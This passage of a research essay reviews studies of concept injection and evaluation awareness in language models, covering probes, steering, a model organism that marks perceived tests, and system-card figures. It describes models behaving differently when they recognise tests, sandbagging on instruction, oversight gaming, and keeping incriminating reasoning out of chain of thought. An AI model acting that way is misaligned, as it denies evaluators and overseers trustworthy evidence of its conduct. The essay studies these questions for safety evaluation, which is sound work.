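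| Document | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| Filler | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.74 | 2.04 |
| Poetic text | 46.9% | 30.2% | −0.44 | 0.30 |

These values of d′ are rough because the percentages are average probabilities, not counts of answers. An average of 39.9% could mean about 40% for every concept, or nearly 100% for some and nearly 0% for others. Rounding alone could also put the first figure in the column anywhere from 0 to about 0.27.

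Without an injection, every trial with the same document has the same text, so the model gives "yes" the same probability each time, and only the sampling of the answer is random. The d′ in the table therefore measures how well one could tell from a single sampled answer whether there had been an injection. Someone who could read the logits might do much better. If every injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, the logits would separate the two kinds of trial perfectly.

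Even so, the explanation did more than make the model readier to say "yes". If it had only loosened the criterion, leaving d′ at 0.13, then raising hits to 39.9% would have raised false alarms to about 35%, but they rose only to 0.8%. The poetic text, by contrast, brought the criterion close to neutral, but the model then said "yes" less often when there was an injection than when there wasn't.

The filler document may have helped because it was part of the first message, so including it meant the injection covered many more tokens. That can't be why the explanation worked so much better than filler of the same length.

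The wording of the question mattered too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without saying how they might have made it so. The average of the model's accuracy with and without an injection was then between 68% and 84%, and highest with the filler. But this question differs from asking whether a concept was injected. If the concept of bread is prominent in the model's processing, the model can truthfully say that a concept stands out without registering that anyone put it there.

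No single prompt worked well for every model. Llama 3.3 70B reached 75.2% accuracy without a document but only 37.9% with the explanation, because it then said "yes" on 97% of the trials without an injection. Qwen2.5 72B reached 88.6% with the explanation and did about as well with several documents that explained nothing. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could have reached very different conclusions about these models depending on which prompt they chose.

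### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model say "yes" to everything or make it less certain about everything, and either effect could be mistaken for detection. If "no" normally leads "yes" by 6 logits, "yes" has a probability of about 0.25%. An injection that disturbs the model enough to halve that lead raises the probability to 4.7%, and it would do the same for any question with the same lead.

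*Introspection or entropy?* raises this objection to the results in open models, reporting that injections also increased "yes" answers to unrelated factual questions, by an amount that depended on how confident the model was initially. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, likewise found that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success on the yes-or-no question.

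Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested for such a shift with control questions. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" This is weaker evidence against a shift than it looks, because a probability very close to 0 barely moves even when its logit changes a great deal. The explanation and injection together raised the logit by about 4.4, enough to take a probability from 0.8% to 40%. The same increase would take a probability of 0.0001% to less than 0.01%.

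Questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, make a better control. A shift of 4.4 logits would take them from 50% to nearly 99%, but they moved by at most 8 points on average. Questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, weaken the researchers' interpretation more. They moved by up to 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection with the explanation. Some of the effect could therefore come from a disturbance that matters most when the model is unsure.

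However, greater uncertainty can't explain the result with the poetic text. It should have pulled the answer towards 50%, but the injection moved the answer from 46.9% to 30.2%.

A forced-choice test avoids the push towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Llama 3.1 8B was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also correctly picked the stronger of two injections 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model was sensitive to the injections, even though its yes-or-no answers were worthless as evidence of detection.

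The model might still have picked the sentence because it stood out, without distinguishing an injection from other causes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this in 2026 and found that models could not reliably tell changes to their activations from matched changes to their input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the input also changes the activations, so a model might have access to its internal state and misidentify only the source of the change. That seems right, but then the model's "yes" is evidence of something unusual, not specifically of an injection.

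### How the model produces its default "no"

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer of Qwen, the injection began to raise the probability of "yes" at about layer 48. The increase peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% with the explanation, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where these models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its value without an injection. On ordinary questions whose answer was "no", injections lowered the ratio.

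The logit lens can be inaccurate in middle layers, so we can't treat its 100% as an answer the model was about to give. The comparison with ordinary questions is better evidence, because any general distortion from the lens or the injection should have affected the results for those questions too.

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, another open model. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model reported an injection on about 39% of trials, with no false alarms. They then broke the later computation into parts using transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with a large dictionary of features that are easier to interpret.

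They found two kinds of feature. The features they call gates, in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "no". The most important gate is very active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as an injection gets stronger. Its activity also falls when the experimenter subtracts the concept vector instead of adding it, so the gate responds to the size of a disturbance in either direction. Evidence carriers, which are most common just after the injection, respond more strongly as the injection grows and suppress the gates. Each carrier is sensitive to a different direction. Some respond to particular topics, such as geological terms, and others to things like interjections in informal text.

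So the model says "no" by default, and an injection gets a "yes" if it excites enough evidence carriers to turn off the gates. Interventions support this account:

- Returning the gates to their activity without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.
- Copying the gates' activity from injected trials into plain ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time, although there was none.
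- Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

Removing the features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" hardly changed detection. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing only the highest-ranked ones had a modest effect. The account therefore describes the gates much more precisely than the evidence carriers that feed into them.

This is the kind of evidence the use view requires, because it traces the path from the planted vector to the answer. It also shows what a strict criterion can look like inside a network. The concept "Monuments", which the model never reported, suppressed the main gate less than concepts it often reported did.

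The gates seem to come largely from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports gave no information. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, real detection did not appear after supervised fine-tuning but did after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Teaching a model to say "no" by default can make it a better detector, because a "yes" is informative if only a disturbance can turn that default off.

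Post-training can also make a model too inclined to deny detecting a signal or to refuse to answer. When Macar and colleagues weakened this tendency, detection rose considerably, though false alarms also rose a little.

### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into their two large models. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection on any plain trial, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

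The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, then fill in a plausible answer. They compare this with a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson, which argued that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour because they can't observe its real causes.

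A second experiment supports the view that detection and naming rely on separate mechanisms. The researchers replaced the model's usual first reply, "Ok," with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4, and it produced no false alarms. Correct naming fell sharply when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, which suggests that the model often named the concept only because the vector was still pushing it to talk about it.

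Their controls weaken the evidence for detection, though. At many layers, injections made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this didn't happen, it claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections to itself more often than that, so some of the effect remains, but much of the raw detection rate may come from a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

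Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", asked for the right number, and read the answer at layer 62 with the logit lens. With the explanation, the readout carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept they had injected. The right concept got an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. The model nearly always identified "programming" and "truth" when they were injected, but it also chose them for many other concepts, and it almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

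Making a model more likely to use words about bread can't make it pick the right number from a shuffled list, so the information about content must have survived in some form. But Lederman and Mahowald object that this only shows the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. The information was greatest under a prompt where the yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

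People disagree partly about what the signal is. It could be the planted concept, such as bread, or the fact that somebody has interfered. A model that writes about bread after an injection is using the first signal and may be insensitive to the second. Anthropic's study of the J-space found that the part of a planted concept inside that space accounted for most of the concept's effect on such reports. This finding also concerns how the concept reaches the answer more than whether the model registers the interference.

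The distinction also limits what these experiments imply about ordinary signals. vgel and colleagues argue that a model that can detect an injected concept can presumably access its natural activations too. This inference would be easier to make if the model read the concept's content. If the model only registers that its activations are abnormal, the same mechanism would not help with a few extra sea words, because those activations are normal.

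### A null result with a probe beside it

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. The alterations affected a point in the residual stream, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions). Each altered run was paired with an unaltered sham run. Over 11,216 pairs, the models' reports had an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

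A null result like this could mean that the alteration was too weak to leave a trace, or that the test couldn't have registered a correct report. Ferrara checked both. In the two models for which he had calibrated the strength of the alteration, a linear probe on the activations identified the altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. At deeper layers, up to the last one before the answer, it made no errors on new data. And a model that he had fine-tuned to report such alterations was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, using directions that were not in its training data. (The d′ of 5.15 that he reports for this model is about what the standard correction gives for perfect scores on 100 trials of each kind, so it is a ceiling and not a measurement.)

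Ferrara also has a good criticism of earlier controls. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise of the same size as their concept vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concepts. But two vectors of the same size can disrupt later layers to very different degrees, and a model might respond to the disruption. Ferrara proposes using random changes that match the concept vectors in their effect on the output. He achieved this for only one model, so his study provides little evidence about how large the problem is.

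The AUC of 0.5007 is less decisive than it appears. Ferrara puts the models' advantage over chance at no more than 0.15 percentage points of AUC. A bound that tight from 11,216 pairs suggests that a model gave the same answer to both members of nearly every pair. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer, so its AUC was exactly 0.500. As with the 200 "no" answers about the sea, we can't learn from constant answers what evidence was behind them. However, Qwen's stated confidence was lower after an alteration, and it separated altered from sham runs with an AUC of 0.647.

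Ferrara recognises that his result concerns what the models say outright, which is what matters to somebody who relies on a model's answers. But the result doesn't show that the models are insensitive to the alterations, and it doesn't conflict with the logit shifts in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study. The successes in sampled answers also came mostly from larger models, and from planted concepts rather than altered attention heads.

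### Whether training reveals detection or creates it

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to report concept vectors added to its activations. Rivera added each vector only at the last token of the prompt. The training data paired 40 injected concepts with sentences such as "I detect an injected thought about castle", and paired prompts without an injection with a denial. Fine-tuning trained a set of added parameters equal to about 0.45% of the model.

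| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 1.2% | 95% |
| Also names the concept correctly | 0.4% | 70% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 6.7% | 0% |

The trained model named 85% of new concepts correctly at the weakest of the four strengths, but this fell to 55% at the strongest, partly because the model began to repeat itself. The false-alarm rate comes from 60 plain trials, one for each concept. Plain trials contain no concept vector, so the trial for "volcano" is the same test as the trial for "galaxy", and the 60 trials are weaker evidence than 60 different tests would be.

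The model may have detected injections all along and learned to report them through training, or training may have built a detector. Success on new concepts fits both readings, because a newly built detector could also generalise. Correctly naming the concept doesn't decide between them either, because the injected vector itself makes the name more likely. In a related 2026 study, Rivera and Africa found that injected vectors gradually turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the layers of a trained model. If the same computation is missing before training, that favours the second reading.

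Macar and colleagues have better evidence that some ability was there beforehand. They left Gemma's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to the activations on every trial. Because the vector is always the same, it can't carry information about whether there is an injection or which concept it contains. Yet it raised detection by 75 points on 100 new concepts, with no false alarms, so the information must have reached the answer through weights the model already had. They conclude that the vector mainly amplifies existing mechanisms, though the route to the answer also changed somewhat, with the main gate mattering less and later features mattering more.

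The explanatory document in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study is an even lighter intervention because it is only text. The model could learn from it that detection was possible, but not on which trials to say "yes".

The best way to tell whether training or a new prompt revealed an ability or created it is to look for sensitivity in the model's output beforehand. Gemma already reported some injections with no false alarms, and Llama 3.1 8B could locate them in a forced choice, so further elicitation in those models would mostly reveal an ability they already had. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the shift from 0.2% to 0.3% is weak evidence alone, but the rise in the later layers also suggests sensitivity. DeepSeek-7B showed no such sensitivity, reporting 3 of 240 real injections and 4 injections in 60 trials without one. Unless its logits or a forced choice showed otherwise, the reasonable conclusion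 is that it encoded the planted concepts and that training created its ability to report them.

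## Whether encoding a test situation predicts what a model says and does

An experimenter who plants a concept in a model knows what the signal is and when it is present. Both are harder to establish when the signal is that somebody is testing the model. Developers decide whether to release a model partly on how it behaves in tests, and the tests are of little use if the model behaves better whenever it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because it mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

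Researchers often measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, with a probe that separates the two kinds of prompt. Saying that a model "knows" it is being tested could mean that it encodes this difference, acts on it, or could report it.

### The first probes and a claim about size

Asking a model a question like "Does this look like a test?" suggests the answer, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked at the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built one probe from prompts that ask whether the model is aware of being evaluated and end with either "Yes" or "No". The probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the two answers.

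On a separate set of test prompts and ordinary requests, this probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The probe clearly did better than these baselines, although the researchers had used the same prompts to choose its layer from 80 options.

Steering along the probe's direction had little effect on behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Prompt text about being deployed recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, while steering recovered less than 5%. The model could evidently respond to information about deployment, but adding the probe's direction was a poor way to supply it.

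Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness grows as a power law with model size. They scored each model by its best layer, using the distance of the AUC from 0.5 in either direction, so an AUC of 0.2 counted as much as one of 0.8.

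This is defensible on the permissive view, because a probe that reliably ranks tests below ordinary prompts can be reversed and is as informative as one that ranks them above. But the training prompts have already fixed which end of the direction stands for a test. If new tests fall at the other end, the direction probably tracks something that accompanied tests in the training prompts and ordinary use in the new ones. Truth probes that ranked false negated statements above true ones had a similar fault. The graphs of Chaudhary and colleagues show only the distance from 0.5, so readers can't tell which models' best probes ranked tests below ordinary prompts.

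Choosing the best layer also inflates the score, as it does for any probe. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from, so chance alone would make scores rise slightly with model size.

The choice of models matters more. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis, citing anomalous patterns and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. Qwen's scores did not rise with size. They kept Gemma-3-27B, although its best layer was the third, almost as early as the best layer of one Qwen model, which was the second. For GPT-OSS-20B, the score also depended heavily on the template that formats its conversations. The results support a trend within the families they kept, but not a general law. They also don't support the claim that the law can forecast deceptive behaviour, because the study measured no behaviour.

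### Tests also look different from ordinary requests

Benchmarks often use numbered options and fixed templates, while users write more loosely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's format from its purpose by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four kinds of prompt. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only benchmark questions and users' requests, and a second probe on all four kinds. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

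| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. Length can't explain its success, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and users' requests. The probe still classified nearly all the requests as ordinary after they were rewritten in an academic tone with their structure unchanged.

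The second probe seems to distinguish prompts by purpose, but the evidence for this is weak. It was trained on prompts from all four sources, so it could have learned to identify each source instead. The opening line of a dialogue gives a model hardly any reason to suspect a test, so a probe that classifies every such line as a test is probably responding to something other than the model's recognition of a test.

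Labelling prompts by their source is also a problem because "test" describes why somebody sent a prompt, which the model can only infer. If a user pastes in a multiple-choice question, the model may reasonably take it for a test, but a probe that detects this will be scored as wrong. Format is one of the clues by which a model could recognise a test, so sensitivity to format doesn't rule out evaluation awareness, but it does mean that a probe's success on benchmarks and chats can't establish that the model has it.

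### Probe scores, statements and steering in six models

Heidari and colleagues compared what models encode about being tested with what they say. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts. The task was the same within each pair, but the researchers told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt as the probe's direction.

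They tested this direction on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, and 100 real requests to a chatbot. In every model, the AUC at the best layer was above 0.7. Random directions had an AUC near 0.5.

The matched pairs control for topic and style in training, but the MASK prompts and real requests used in the test still differ in topic, style and length, and the direction may overlap with one of those differences. The result for Nemotron, the largest model, suggests that this can happen. At the last token of the prompt, the probe worked only in the first few layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the middle and late layers had an AUC of about 0.3, so MASK prompts looked more like ordinary use than real requests did. The direction pointed the other way for the mathematics and trivia benchmarks that the researchers had used to set the probe's cut-off.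 The measure used by Chaudhary and colleagues would treat an AUC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7.

Heidari and colleagues then generated three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated the answers from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for an answer that the model openly changes because it believes it is being evaluated. Depending on the model, 93.9% to 99.8% of the answers received a 0.

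The low rates probably aren't due to GPT-5.4's instructions to choose the lower rating when unsure. On a looser scale from 0 to 100, it gave positive ratings to more than half of the answers from the fine-tuned Olmo models, but most of those answers only discussed the role that the prompt had assigned. The researchers read 80 answers that GPT-5.4 had rated 0 on the first scale and high on the second, and only 4 explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

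Prompt by prompt, the probe's score hardly predicted the rating. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model at every layer. This sounds like almost no relation, but the statements are so rare that even a perfect probe would have a fairly low correlation. If a share p of answers mentions being tested, and one ignores the few ratings above 1, the correlation depends on the AUC as follows:

ρ = (2·AUC − 1) · √(3p(1 − p))

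For Qwen3-32B, p is about 5.3%, so the correlation can't exceed 0.39. The observed peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the correlation is in the opposite direction from the one expected. For Nemotron, p is 0.17%, so even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.07.

The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative than the low correlation itself. In four of the six models, the best random direction had a higher correlation than the probe's peak. In Qwen3-32B, the best random direction reached 0.134, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. Random directions could reach such correlations if some kinds of MASK prompt lead to more remarks about testing than others, because any direction that separates those kinds would help predict the remarks. In several of the published examples, a remark that this may be a test follows a request to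 confirm an earlier answer.

The comparison is also limited because every MASK prompt is a test. A model could register all 1,000 as tests about equally strongly and remark on it only when something in the prompt brings it up. The result shows that the probe poorly predicts which tests a model will remark on, but a model may still have to recognise a test to remark on it.

Steering had a much clearer effect. The researchers pushed the activations of four of the models towards the "evaluator" end of the direction. At the most effective settings, the average rating rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, from starting values below 0.1. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and steering sometimes caused it to give no answer. Since the direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, adding it may simply make a model more likely to talk about evaluators.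 Steering with a direction for an unrelated topic would help show how much of the effect is specific to tests.

In both Olmo models, the probe worked better after supervised fine-tuning, and the share of answers with some stated awareness also rose, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. But fine-tuning changes a great deal about how a model answers, so it could have produced both changes without one causing the other.

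### What each view concludes about the six models

On the permissive view, all six models detected the difference between the two sets of prompts. Whether they detected that the MASK prompts were tests depends on how far one can rule out differences in style and topic as the explanation.

The use view leaves the question open, because steering doesn't show that later layers respond to the component a real test produces along the direction. Its defenders would want researchers to remove that component during a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

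On the report view, a model's failure to mention that it is being tested is only weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test, because nobody asked it. Students sitting an exam know that it is an exam without saying so in every answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a large difference between what models report unprompted and what they report when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's figures for two versions of Claude.

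| Model | Mentioned being evaluated unprompted | Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. But without false-alarm rates from ordinary conversations, it is unclear whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests better or is just more likely to call any conversation a test. Asking the model whether it is being tested may also lead it to recognise a test that it had not recognised while answering.

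### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To check a measure of unstated awareness, researchers need to know which prompts a model has taken for tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a property so that researchers can study it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign.

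When the prompt identified the model as a member of this family, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and to 14.8% of its answers to real chat requests. The MMLU figure fell to 0.1% when the prompt also said that this was not an evaluation, so the sign doesn't depend on format alone. But the figure was still 98.3% when the prompt said that the model was in deployment. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the sign to only 5.0% of its answers unless the prompt announced an evaluation.

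The sign is better understood as a trained report, although Donnelly and colleagues treat it as the true label for evaluation awareness. For the second stage of training, they kept benchmark prompts on which the sign appeared and chat requests on which it didn't. This rewards the model for telling benchmarks from chats, which brings back part of the confound that Devbunova described. The sign corresponded fairly well to the original model's remarks about test questions, but not to its remarks about the intentions behind a request.

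The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model produced it. They built all the tools on the original model, so none had been trained on what the sign meant.

| Method | Median AUC over four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| The four probes built from contrasting prompts | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Best readout from the Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
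| Best readout from a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 |

The best probe's AUC varied widely around its median. It was 0.794 on the chat requests but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two sets meant for studying evaluation awareness. Its AUC of 0.850 on the fourth set is weak evidence for the probe, because the first word of each prompt in that set predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The best figures are also the highest from many combinations of method and position.

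The decoders' failure to find the information reliably doesn't show that the model lacks it. Whether the sign appears depends strongly on the prompt and changes little when the model answers the same prompt again, so something in the activations must determine it.

One of the contrastive directions came from the same earlier work as the direction Heidari and colleagues used. Its median AUC was 0.485, close to chance, yet it steered the model better than the other directions Donnelly and colleagues tried. Steering towards evaluation raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it on chat requests from 14.8% to 0.9%. The same dissociation appeared in the six open models, but here it doesn't depend on another model's ratings.

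A direction can steer a model without predicting what it does. Suppose the sign appears whenever x + y is large, and that x is nearly the same for every prompt while y varies. Adding enough to x will produce the sign, but measuring x won't show which prompts produce it without that addition. In this experiment, x might represent an explicit statement about an evaluator, and y how much the prompt looks like an exam question.

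Alternatively, the model might recognise a test only while reasoning about it, after the point where the probes worked best. This seems less likely, because on the chat requests the probes' performance fell close to chance when they were used deeper into the reasoning.

### Behaviour that changes without a statement

The § sign shows that a model's output can depend on whether it takes a prompt for a test even when it says nothing about tests, but this model was trained to behave that way. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports related evidence from another model trained to behave differently in tests. The study separated a direction for recognising the situation from a direction for choosing an action. Steering along the first made the model behave more as it did in tests, without a proportional rise in statements about being tested. The study also suggests that when the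 model says it is being tested, this reinforces the change in its behaviour. If so, an evaluator who reads the model's reasoning would tend to catch the larger changes and miss the smaller ones.

The evidence is mixed for models without such training. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on open models' answers. Both studies altered what the model stated, so neither directly measures the effect of unstated awareness.

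A more direct test is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested during an evaluation. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the result in its system card, the report on the model's safety tests. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression produced "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere.

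This comes closer to what the use view requires, since the researchers interfered with representations that the test itself had activated. It suggests that Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat better because of those representations. But a second explanation, from Anthropic, is that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. In that case, the representation would also make the model more careful with real users, and its behaviour in the test would be a fair guide to how it treats them. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same representation while the model handles realistic misuse attempts. If the model becomes less careful there too, the representation isn't specific to tests.

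### How developers word the claim

Anthropic has reported the most about internal measures. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used a tool that describes activations in words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, says that in about 29% of transcripts the model "privately considers" that it may be in a test. It also gives results for individual turns.

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
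|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal sign | 9.4% |
| Internal sign only | 6.5% |
| Statement only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model said outright that it might be in a test in 1.1% of turns, and the internal measure clearly indicated awareness in only about a quarter of those. The two coincided in 0.3% of turns, about four times the 0.07% expected if they were unrelated. The internal measure is therefore related to what the model says, but it missed most stated awareness and may miss unstated awareness at least as often. Some of the 6.5% may also be false alarms. "Privately considers" implies that the model has a thought and keeps it to itself, which is much more than these figures establish.

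One of the contrastive directions that Donnelly and colleagues found to be near chance came from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, though they tested it on a Qwen model. Anthropic says in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that stated awareness is "significantly higher than in prior models". Since stated awareness fell from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, this rise suggests that it doesn't follow a steady trend as models improve. Heidari and colleagues write that Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also records evaluation awareness.

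OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning, in a model's written chain of thought, about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the purpose of the evaluation. In terms of the three senses of detection, verbalized metagaming requires a statement, and oversight gaming requires both a statement and use. Neither category would include a model that acted on awareness it didn't state.

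Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results, and a revision to the card stresses that the metagaming figures cover only what the model writes. The card also reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low rate of stated metagaming would therefore be weak evidence that Astra had failed to recognise a test.

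## How an evaluator can decide, given the purpose of the question

Suppose two teams at a company want to know whether a new model detects when it is being tested. One is building an alarm that goes off when the model's activations look as they do in tests. The other wants to rely on the model's own statements about whether it is in a test. If the activations carry the signal but the model can't report it, the answer is "yes" for the first team and "no" for the second.

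On a fourth view, both answers are correct, because what counts as detection depends on what the person asking wants to do with the answer. Baker and colleagues defend a similar view of representation. They distinguish three levels at which researchers may call an internal state a representation: when it carries information, when that information is useful and in a format the system could use, and when the system actually uses it.

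They don't rank these levels, because each serves different research. A researcher comparing the mathematical properties of a network's layers needs to know only whether the information is present. Explaining how a system could do a task requires knowing whether the information is usable, and explaining why it made a particular mistake requires knowing what information it used. Even the strictest level, which counts only information that affects behaviour now, can leave out information that may matter later. For example, a traveller who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound can't yet respond to its meaning, but the memory may help them learn the language.

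An evaluator can treat reportability as a special case of usability rather than as a fourth level. In this case, the process that needs the information is the one that answers questions.

The best argument for the fourth view is that the facts about encoding, use and report leave little else to discover. Suppose two evaluators agree on what a probe can read, what happens when they remove that information, and what the model says when asked. If they still disagree about whether the model "really" detected the signal, no further experiment would settle their disagreement, and they would make the same predictions about the model. People already treat hearing this way, using different tests without needing to agree on which one shows real hearing. Hospitals often screen newborns by recording the brainstem's response to clicks, while an audiologist fitting an adult's hearing aid relies largely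 on what the patient reports.

Baker and colleagues accept that "really" can matter in other questions, such as whether somebody is really responsible for a crime or really in pain. It can also matter when someone accuses a model of lying about a test. People disagree about what lying requires, and stating the purpose of the question doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### Choosing the sense before seeing the data

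One objection to this view is that it lets evaluators pick whichever sense of "detect" suits the conclusion they want. A developer could say that its model "detects" harmful requests because a probe finds them in the activations, and that it "doesn't detect" tests because it never mentions them. If both signals were encoded but unreported, the developer would be describing the same pattern in opposite ways.

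Evaluators can help prevent this by writing down the purpose, the sense of "detect" it requires and the result that would count against the claim before they see any data. An evaluator who expects a strong probe result and no mention of the signal in the model's output could still choose a convenient purpose in advance, so the people who will rely on the result should choose the purpose, and the evaluator should publish the results for every sense she tested.

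Evaluations often lack this discipline. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2025 that many tests of whether models secretly misbehave relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. If evaluators don't state a hypothesis in advance, they can count almost any striking transcript as evidence.

The wording of a result can also suggest more than the method supports. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 185 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that the wording could do this in 53.5% of the claims. For example, a claim might describe a circuit as *the* mechanism when the experiment had shown only that changing the circuit changed the output. They stress that this doesn't make the findings wrong. The figure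 is rough, because language models labelled the claims, and the rates from seven of them ranged from 34% to 66%.

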